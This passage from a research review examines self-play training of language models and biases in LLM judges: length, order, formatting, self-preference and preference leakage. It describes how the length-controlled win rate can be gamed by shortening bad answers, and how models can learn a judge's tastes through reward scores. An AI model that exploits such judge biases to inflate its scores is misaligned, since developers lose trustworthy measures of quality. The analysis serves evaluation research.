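SERL and SpyRL need a supply of articles or story prompts. In a third group of methods, the model also writes the tasks. One role, the Challenger, tries to write tasks that are hard for another role, the Solver, which trains to answer them well.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both Challenger and Solver, with a special prompt for the Challenger role. A separate reward model scores the Solver's answers, and the Challenger's reward rises as those scores fall. A frozen copy of the starting model also scores the quality of the whole exchange, to discourage nonsensical tasks.

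Kuba and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Language Self-Play and used the starting model as the baseline on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge. The trained model's win rate was 40.6%. They give ties no credit and put the starting model's win rate against itself at one third, with equal shares of wins, ties and losses. The trained model is therefore about seven points above parity.

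Ordinary reinforcement learning on the instructions in Stanford's Alpaca dataset gave 40.9% in the same test, so the self-written tasks worked about as well as ready-made ones. When Kuba and colleagues applied Language Self-Play to the resulting model, the score rose to 43.1%, a difference of roughly 18 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The score rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on the conversational questions from Vicuna, one of AlpacaEval's component sets, but fell on those from Koala, another component set.

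A fixed reward model limits how far this can go, because once the Solver's answers all score highly, the reward no longer separates better answers from worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model, called the Judge, alongside the Challenger and the Solver. The Judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the model produced them. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

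Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude judged the Solver's answer better in 87.9% of the first kind of pair in round one, and in about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. For the assembled answers, agreement was only 21.1% in round one, didn't pass 50% until round four, and later reached 70% to 80%. So for the first three rounds, half of the Judge's training pairs came from a rule that Claude's judgments usually contradicted.

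On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as baseline and Qwen3.6-27B as judge, J-Zero raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base from 6.22% to 28.56% and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 12.93% to 33.53%. These are by far the largest relative gains of any method here, largely because base models have learned to continue text but have had little or no training as assistants. Much of what J-Zero taught them was probably how to answer a request. The ordinary Qwen3-8B, which has had assistant training, scored 52.37% before SERL began, although with a different judge.

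Two other results support this reading. Chu and colleagues also applied J-Zero to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already works as an assistant, and its average over three open-ended benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, rose only from 16.97 to 17.32. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as baseline and Google's Gemma 4 31B as judge, J-Zero more than doubled the scores of both base models, from 0.9% to 2.2% for the smaller and from 1.7% to 3.9% for the larger, but they still lost nearly every comparison.

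Training the Judge improved the results. With the Judge frozen, the smaller base model's average on the same three benchmarks rose from 9.58 to 16.37, compared with 20.81 for the full method, so about 60% of the gain didn't require changing the Judge. J-Zero also isn't strictly free of outside data, because its Judge starts as a reward model that other researchers trained on preferences.

SCOPE, by Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), uses no outside reward model. Its Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A frozen copy of the starting model, which is also given the article, writes a list of criteria for a good answer. The Solver is given only the task and has to search for the information. The frozen copy then marks each criterion as met or not, and the share met is the main part of the Solver's reward. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver meets about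 half the criteria, so the tasks should stay hard but possible.

Kwan and colleagues report an average score over eight benchmarks, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as judge. The average rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B and from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B. Most of the benchmarks grade each answer separately, so these scores aren't win rates. The largest gains were on research questions where searching helps.

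The part closest to the other studies is Arena-Hard's creative-writing set, where the usual baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three models' scores rose from 8.5 to 13.9, from 14.8 to 18.7 and from 24.9 to 28.4. These gains are modest, but SCOPE's tasks all come from encyclopedia articles, so some of the improvement must have carried over to fiction. Kwan and colleagues also trained each model on about 9,000 prompts that other researchers had collected, which lowered the creative-writing scores of two models, Qwen3-8B from 24.9 to 21.0 and OLMo-3-7B from 14.8 to 12.8.

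### Refining answers

With self-refinement, a win rate can combine two improvements. The model may have learned to write better answers, or it may get more attempts at each one. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), only the second is possible, because the method doesn't change the model.

Such prompting doesn't suit every model. *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller models often make their answers worse when they revise them, and set out to train them to revise well. The method starts with pairs of better and worse answers to the same question. The model learns to write the better answer both from the question alone and from the question together with the worse answer and a request to improve it. A further stage of preference training makes the model more likely to turn a worse answer into a better one and less likely to do the reverse.

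The trained model then makes its own data by answering new questions and revising each answer several times. At each revision, it can discard the previous version and start again. A reward model can pick the best and worst versions for the next round of training. Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that treats the last version as better than the first without checking.

They applied this to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the standard judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

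| Training round | Direct answers | Refined answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 62.3% |

Refinement added 17.5 points after the first round and 17.3 after the second. The second round improved the direct answers by 12.3 points and the refined ones by 12.1. The model got better at writing but gained about as much from revising as before, although Zeng and colleagues describe both abilities as improving together.

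Zeng and colleagues emphasize the 62.3% win rate and compare it with 57.5% for GPT-4o. But their smaller model revised its answers, while GPT-4o answered once. When both answer directly, GPT-4o leads by 12.5 points. Refinement also affects the comparison with Iterative DPO, a method that repeats preference training without teaching refinement. They report a lead of 27.8 points over it, which puts Iterative DPO at 34.5%, but their model's direct answers lead by only 10.5 points. The 50.3% they report on Arena-Hard is also for refined answers.

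## How far do length and presentation order sway a judge?

In a recent test on news summaries, the longer summary won about three quarters of comparisons, and swapping the order of the two summaries reversed up to half of a judge's choices. A standard statistical correction for length, the length-controlled win rate, halves SERL's measured gain on AlpacaEval 2. Order seems to matter most when two outputs are close in quality, as outputs from successive versions of one model often are.

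### Length and order in news summaries

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B each summarized every article, giving six pairs of summaries per article. Four judges read every pair in both orders, for 2,400 verdicts each. The study used a logical check instead of human raters. Swapping two summaries can't change which one is better, so a judge that changes its choice must have been wrong once.

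The summarizers had a limit of a tenth of the article's length, and some fell far short of it. GLM-4.5-Air's median first draft was 23% of the target length. When the judges compared first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then used a program to count the words in each draft, report the difference from the target to the model, and prompt it to rewrite until the summary came within 10% of the target. After that, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser shrank to about one word.

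The fall from 74% to 57% reflects differences in content as well as bias. A summary at a quarter of its allowed length leaves out facts a reader would want, and the rewriting added content, not just words.

With length controlled, presentation order became the main problem. The judges had to pick a winner, and swapping the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices, depending on the judge and on whether the prompt put the article before or after the summaries. Choosing at random would reverse 50%. The table shows how often each judge chose the same position both times.

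| Judge | Article first: chose 1st summary twice | Article first: chose 2nd twice | Article last: chose 1st twice | Article last: chose 2nd twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article, though GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one point when the article came last. Moving the article reversed the bias for three of the four judges, so the direction of the bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

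When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 75.6% of its verdicts. A developer who used this judge and always showed the new model's summary first could report a win rate of about 76% for a model no better than the old one.

Some reversals could be random, since a judge may answer the same prompt differently each time. To check, Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, placing the article last in each prompt. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed only 2% to 4% of their choices between runs, so order explains most of their reversals. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11% to 15%, so randomness probably explains a fair share of theirs.

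### Why order matters most between similar outputs

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see a clear difference in quality. The summaries in their test were equally long and close to paraphrases of one another, but the judges had to pick one. In a separate run that allowed the answer "Equal", three of the judges used it, and the pairs they called equal in both orders were somewhat more alike in meaning than the pairs where they picked a winner.

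Another of their results fits less well with the idea that judges rely on position when summaries are hard to tell apart. The pairs with reversals were barely more alike than the others (0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where identical texts score 1). The measure may be too crude to settle the question, because it compares what two texts are about, and two summaries with different content can be equally good.

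SERL's results support the idea better. GPT-4o also had to pick a winner in this evaluation by Ou and colleagues, so a tie means that its verdicts were contradictory. The table lists these ties for SERL's 300 story prompts.

| Comparison | Ties out of 300 |
|---|---|
| SERL after 8 training steps, against its starting model | 247 |
| SERL after 48 steps, against its starting model | 213 |
| SERL against the third round of Self-Rewarding | 183 |
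| SERL against GPT-4o | 88 |
| SERL against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 |

The first three comparisons are between models trained from the same Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4o gave conflicting verdicts on most of their stories. Random verdicts would produce about 150 ties, so position must have decided many of the 247. The problem was smaller on summaries, but SERL and its starting model still tied on nearly half the articles (137).

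When one model is clearly stronger, order seems to matter much less. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges each compared a stronger and a weaker model ten times in each order, and the same model won overall every time. Some verdicts on individual prompts still changed between runs.

Judges are therefore at their worst when developers ask them to compare a new version of a model with the previous one. Judging each pair in both orders stops position from favoring either version, but it turns many pairs into ties instead of showing which version is better.

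A judge can also give the same verdict in both orders and be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. When a judge chose the same answer in both orders, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. When its verdict reversed, it was right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs was 50%. Qwen3-8B, which is also the judge in SERL's training, reversed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs but only 17% of MT-Bench pairs.

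Position bias also varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the summary shown first in both orders once. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 68 and 38. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five other judges, but that test used pairs of identical texts and allowed ties. A judge can easily see that two identical texts are equal, so the result is weak evidence about how it would judge two different summaries of similar quality.

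### Letting the judge call a tie

Letting judges declare a tie often failed on its own to make their verdicts more consistent, though it should help if they fall back on position when they have to choose. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the simple prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice less often, but on 26% of pairs it now answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet with the article first, its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70%.

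Combining "Equal" with a step called reflection worked better. Without naming a winner, the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary on four criteria: factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compared the two summaries on each criterion with both analyses in view. This cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations. For example, disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4% for GPT-4o-mini with the article last.

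Those percentages overstate the benefit for someone who now uses a simple prompt. They compare the full method with criterion-by-criterion judging that has neither "Equal" nor reflection, and that version was often less consistent than simply asking which summary is better. Measured against the simple forced choice, the full method lowered disagreement in seven of the eight combinations and raised it in one, from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. (This comparison is rough, because one figure counts overall verdicts and the other counts verdicts on single criteria.)

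Much of the new consistency also came from ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Disagreement was still highest on informativeness, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. Two summaries of the same length can include different facts, and deciding which facts matter more is the hard part of the task. Without human ratings, it's unknown whether the more consistent verdicts were more accurate.

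### How the length-controlled win rate works

Zarei and colleagues dealt with length by changing the outputs before judging. Dubois and colleagues leave the outputs alone and estimate afterwards what the judge would have preferred at equal lengths. They fit a logistic regression, a formula that adds up several effects and turns the sum into a probability:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

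As before, m is the evaluated model, b the baseline and x the prompt. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), turns any number u into a probability, and u = 0 gives 50%. The three terms do the following:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the general advantage of the model over the baseline in the judge's eyes.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's output minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens large values, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts for this model depend on length.
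- **Instruction:** γ_x measures how difficult prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the model's chances.

To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × the average over prompts of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Suppose a fitted regression has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient φ of 0.8. The model's answers to prompts A and B are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term for both is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The instruction term is +0.5 for prompt A and −0.5 for prompt B.

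| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the length term | 71.3% | 47.7% | 59.5% |
| Length term set to zero | 57.4% | 33.2% | 45.3% |

The model appears to beat the baseline, but the regression predicts that it would lose if both wrote equally long answers.

The size of the correction depends on φ, which the regression estimates from differences between prompts. If a model wins more often on the prompts where its answer is much longer than the baseline's, φ is large. If its answers were longer by the same amount on every prompt, the regression could not reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality.

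Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: ordinary | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% | 50% | 64% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
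| Mixtral 8x7B | 14% | 18% | 25% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9% | 16% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points. The correction reduced that to about 10 points and nearly eliminated the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of human voters on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

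A developer could try to exploit the correction by making bad answers very short, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They now add a small penalty that keeps φ from growing too large, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, so the attack still partly works.

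### When extra length is a merit

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, so correcting for length can remove part of what the evaluation should measure. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's prompts in several styles and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The judge preferred the original answer to the same answer pasted three times, so it was not rewarding length alone.

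People also compared some of the answers. The "enhanced" style in the table came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Style | Human raters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In every row, the raw win rate is closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled score is. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. However, the human raters saw answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled score estimates the win rate at equal length, so it needn't match the human win rate.

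Their other experiment is a fairer test. They had GPT-4 Turbo write baseline answers in five ranges of length, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each new answer with a baseline answer from the same range. Human raters now preferred the enhanced answers 58.9% of the time, and the judge 57.8%. The length-controlled score for these answers was 49.4%, about equal to the baseline, so the correction seems to have removed credit for some real quality as well as for length. However, a model that has to reach 800 words may pad its answer, which would make it easier to beat.

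Some judges reward padding. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

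Whether to control for length therefore depends on the task as well as the judge. Exceeding the intended length of a summary or a 200-word story is a fault or at best no advantage, but a request for advice has no such limit, and many readers would want the fuller answer. For general questions like AlpacaEval's, it makes sense to report scores both with and without length control.

### Length in SERL's results

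SERL's results depend heavily on which score is used. The table gives its AlpacaEval 2 results and average answer lengths, which are probably in characters. The baseline answers, from GPT-4 Turbo, average 2,049.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (starting model) | 3,100 | 55.07% | 52.37% |
| SERL | 3,017 | 69.88% | 59.90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,487 | 44.70% | 57.77% |

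Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 10 points behind the untrained Qwen3-8B on the raw score but 5 points ahead on the length-controlled score. Claude's answers are less than half as long as Qwen's.

SERL raised the raw score by 14.81 points but the length-controlled score by only 7.53. Longer answers don't explain this gap, because answers became slightly shorter during training. The length correction took 10.0 points off SERL's score and only 2.7 off the starting model's. The difference between raw and controlled scores also grew during training, from 2.0 points after 8 steps to 8.1 after 48, while average length fell from 3,065 to 2,869.

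Since the average length barely changed, the link between length and winning probably became stronger. SERL may have learned to write more on prompts where detail helps it win and less on others, keeping the average about the same. Or its longer answers may have improved the most, in which case the regression counts a real improvement as an effect of length. Average lengths can't distinguish these explanations, but win rates calculated separately for different ranges of length difference could. The 7.53 points are the more cautious estimate of SERL's gain, and they may be too low.

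SERL's win rates on summaries and stories are not corrected for length. Its summaries were 12% longer than the starting model's, a difference of roughly 20 words, and its stories were 21% longer. Zarei and colleagues found a strong link between length and winning even though the average length gap in their data was smaller. But GPT-4o, the judge of SERL's outputs, also preferred SERL's summaries to Online-DPO's, which were one and a half times as long, and SERL's stories to Meta-Rewarding's, which were a third longer. Length therefore probably explains only part of SERL's advantage, though Ou and colleagues would need to repeat the test with texts of equal length to be sure.

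### SERL's controls during training

SERL also controls length in its training reward. When one response beats another, the win counts only if the winner's length is between 80% and 120% of the loser's. The win is then weighted by the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 550-token response beats a 500-token one, it gets 0.91 of a win, and if the shorter one wins, it gets 1.10. An 800-token response gets nothing for beating a 500-token one. A response much longer than the other three therefore can't score well, even if the judge prefers it to all of them.

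Without this rule, the average summary length passed 1,000 tokens within a few training steps, close to the 1,024-token output limit. With the rule, it stayed around 600. Ou and colleagues report no win rates for the version without length control, so the rule's effect on quality is unknown.

In a version of SERL without order swaps, the judge developed a preference for whichever response came second, and the model's writing was worse. Against the full SERL model, this version had a win rate of 42.50% on summaries and 48.67% on stories. Its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.01%, compared with 59.90% for the full model. The reward for consistent judging may have strengthened the bias. If a response always appears second and wins for that reason, it rises in the ranking, and the model then earns a reward for verdicts that agree with the ranking.

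### Formatting and labels

Formatting can sway a judge even more than length. Soumik showed the five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown more often than prose by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and Llama 3.3 70B by 40, but GPT-4o by only 10. Two people who compared a small sample of 30 pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, well below the rate of at least 73% for every judge except GPT-4o. A model could therefore raise its win rate with some judges by learning to use more bullet points.

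Labels unrelated to the text also sway judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one response in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of creative writing, the swap changed the share of first responses chosen by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned the dates. A judge's stated reasons, such as GPT-4o's remark that SERL's football summary was slightly more concise, are therefore weak evidence of what decided the verdict.

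## Do judges favour their own outputs and those of related models?

Many judges favour their own outputs and those of related models, but the effect varies widely, and some judges are biased against their own outputs. When several judges rated the same medical answers, each judge rated its own answers higher than the other judges did, by the equivalent of about 17 points of win rate. In a similar test with general questions, judges gave models from their own family about 7 more points.

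Three biases are easy to confuse. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency toward other models in the judge's series, as when a large Qwen model judges a small one. Preference leakage is favouritism toward a model that trained on the judge's outputs or verdicts, whichever company built it. A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge that wrote none of the texts, but that judge may still belong to the same series as one of the models being compared, or have helped to train it.

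A judge can easily be related to one of the models it compares. In J-Zero's AlpacaEval 2 test, a Qwen judge compared Qwen models with GPT-4 Turbo, so family preference would raise the Qwen models' scores. In its Arena-Hard test, Google's Gemma 4 31B compared the same models with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so family preference would lower the Qwen scores. J-Zero's gains are more reliable than its absolute scores, because the same judges scored the models before and after training.

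### Bias or better writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided early evidence of self-preference. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 evaluated news summaries, including their own. In a separate test, they did better than chance at identifying the summaries they had written. Panickssery and colleagues then trained models further to change how well they recognized their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

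Bias is hard to detect because a strong model may prefer its own output when that output is better. A judge that picks its own story over a rival's 70% of the time may be biased, or it may have written the better story 70% of the time. A judge that picks its rival's work can also be biased toward itself. In SERL's evaluation, GPT-4o preferred Qwen3-8B's stories to its own, giving Qwen3-8B a win rate of 63.5%. If an impartial judge would have given Qwen3-8B 70%, GPT-4o was still favouring itself.

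Roytburg and colleagues attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers to hard questions, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A study of self-preference therefore needs to hold answer quality fixed.

### Answers of known or equal quality

The cleanest way to test for self-preference is to use tasks with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where a judge's own answer was objectively worse than the other model's. On one set of coding problems, the average rate at which judges still chose their own answer ranged from about 40% to 68%. But the researchers also found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified, because their answers were better. This method can identify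 a wrong verdict with certainty, but it can't be used for summaries or stories, where a judge's taste can have more influence.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used quality scores instead. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one, whichever was shown first. They subtracted from this how often the model chose a given answer when comparing two equal answers by other models.

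Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, about 31 points above its comparison rate of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, 23 points below its comparison rate. Among the models with large biases, having judges decide separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking a majority vote, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

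The weak point is the definition of equal quality. The two outside judges differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, so a gap of 0.25 is less than half their average disagreement. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality. Yang and colleagues chose difficult pairs for this check, and the experts' groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of them. Even exact scores would reflect the standards of GPT-5 and Gemini, so Claude may be underrating its own answers, or it may be applying different standards.

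### Several judges, the same answers

A fully crossed panel, in which every judge rates every model, avoids the need for a separate quality score. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel with four older families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own outputs, so the test measures preference for models from the judge's own family.

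The table gives average win rates, with half credit when a judge contradicted itself.

| Family | From its own judge | Other families, from the same judge | From the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Compared with the other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 extra points, so they were equally biased. The average across all four families was 6.7 points. Comparing only the first two columns of numbers would overstate the Qwen judge's bias and hide the Yi judge's, because the other judges also rated Qwen highly and Yi poorly. In those columns, the Qwen judge gave Qwen 16 points more than it gave the other families, while the Yi judge scored Yi the same as the rest.

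Part of that gap comes from the other judges, because each favors its own family's model when that model competes against the family in question. If all four judges are about equally biased, each favors its family by about 5 points compared with a judge unrelated to either model. But the judges contradicted themselves on 55.4% of pairs, and scoring those as ties hides any preference. On the remaining pairs, the gap was 21 points, though more consistent judges have more weight in this subset.

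Awuni and colleagues estimated the family effect on 248 pairs where two people had agreed on a verdict. Adjusting for that verdict barely changed the estimate, so the human verdicts don't explain the effect. The size of the effect is less certain, since removing the Qwen judge reduced it from 6.7 points to 3.7.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to measure self-preference in recent models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Since each extra place means beating one more of seven rivals, this shift equals about 17 points of win rate. All eight judges favored their own answers. In simulated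 conversations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

Other results are weaker or mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave smaller Gemma models 3.8 points more than other judges did, and a Llama judge gave smaller Llama models 2.6 points more, but a Qwen judge gave its own family 2.8 points less.

Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in their test on news summaries. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that both wrote and judged summaries. With the article shown first and no ties allowed, it gave its own summaries a win rate of 55.1%, and the other three judges gave them 55.3%. The difference stayed within 1.5 points in all four versions of the test. The judges disagreed much more about another model's summaries. GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3-235B's summaries 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average.

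This is good evidence against a large bias in that model on that task. But two of the three comparison judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, also come from OpenAI, so any family preference they had would hide GPT-OSS-120b's self-preference. The summaries were also the same length and nearly paraphrases of one another, which left little room for a model's own style.

Crossed panels also can't distinguish self-preference from a general preference for some quality of the writing. A judge that favours short answers will probably write short answers too, and so rank its own highly. If the other judges give less weight to brevity, this looks like self-preference, even if the judge would rank anyone else's short answers just as highly.

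### False labels

Another design keeps the content fixed and changes only the claimed author. Chae and colleagues first removed writing style from the test by having ten models select story ingredients, such as a sentence describing a character or an event, from a shared list of 200. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients, and the models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale.

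Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher ratings on average. Most of this gap came from real differences between the selections. For example, nearly every other judge also gave high ratings to the selections that Kimi K2.6 favored in its own work. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for each judge's strictness, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that barely told the selections apart, placing at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighboring scores. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, although a more flexible analysis of all ten judges found no significant effect.

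Next, they labelled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points, while the true author made no detectable difference. In a smaller test with research proposals, the label also raised overall ratings but lowered feasibility ratings.

Ansari and colleagues found that revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. They used real model names, which carry reputations as well as identifying the judge's own answer. Experiments with false labels can therefore show that a belief about authorship affects ratings, but they don't measure how much bias remains without labels. GPT-4o judged anonymous outputs in the evaluations of SERL and SpyRL. The label effect is more relevant to self-refinement, where a prompt may tell the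 model that it is revising its own draft.

### Do judges favor text they find probable?

A judge might favor its own style without recognizing it as its own. A language model's own writing is usually more predictable to it than other models' writing, meaning that it gives the tokens higher probabilities. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that this predictability causes self-preference. According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka's team found that judges rated predictable text higher than people did.

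Awuni and colleagues tested the idea by recording the probability that each judge assigned to each answer's tokens. The typical probability was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for answers from other families. Judges tended to prefer the more predictable answer, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

The link may not be causal. Good writing may be easier to predict, or a common cause such as similar training data may make a text both familiar and appealing. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

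Chae and colleagues see their unlabelled test as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model had a recognizable pattern of choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them. But every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, so the wording was no more natural to one judge than to another. The result is weak evidence about ordinary stories, where much of the familiarity comes from the wording.

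### Learning a judge's taste

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on text from other models, which then served as judges. Each judge favoured its own student, and the bias was greater for smaller students. It was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

A judge can also pass on a preference through its scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) told or trained a judge to love a particular animal, such as the elephant. They then had small models write lists of invented words or numbers, which could not contain the animal's name, and rewarded the models using the judge's scores. In 17 of 46 set-ups, the model's own preferences moved detectably toward the judge's animal. The effect was very small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the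 judge came from a different model family.

That limit may not apply to preferences about writing. A model's preference for elephants can affect the lists of numbers it writes only through odd statistical traces, but a judge's preference for vivid imagery directly affects its scores for stories. Any model that trains on those scores can learn to write more imagery.

SERL avoids direct leakage by using Qwen3-8B as the judge in training and GPT-4o as the judge in the final evaluation. Family preference should also mostly cancel out, since SERL and its starting model are both Qwen models. But training can still move the writing toward preferences common to both judges, which would raise the win rate whether or not readers share those preferences.

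### SpyRL against the rubric-trained models

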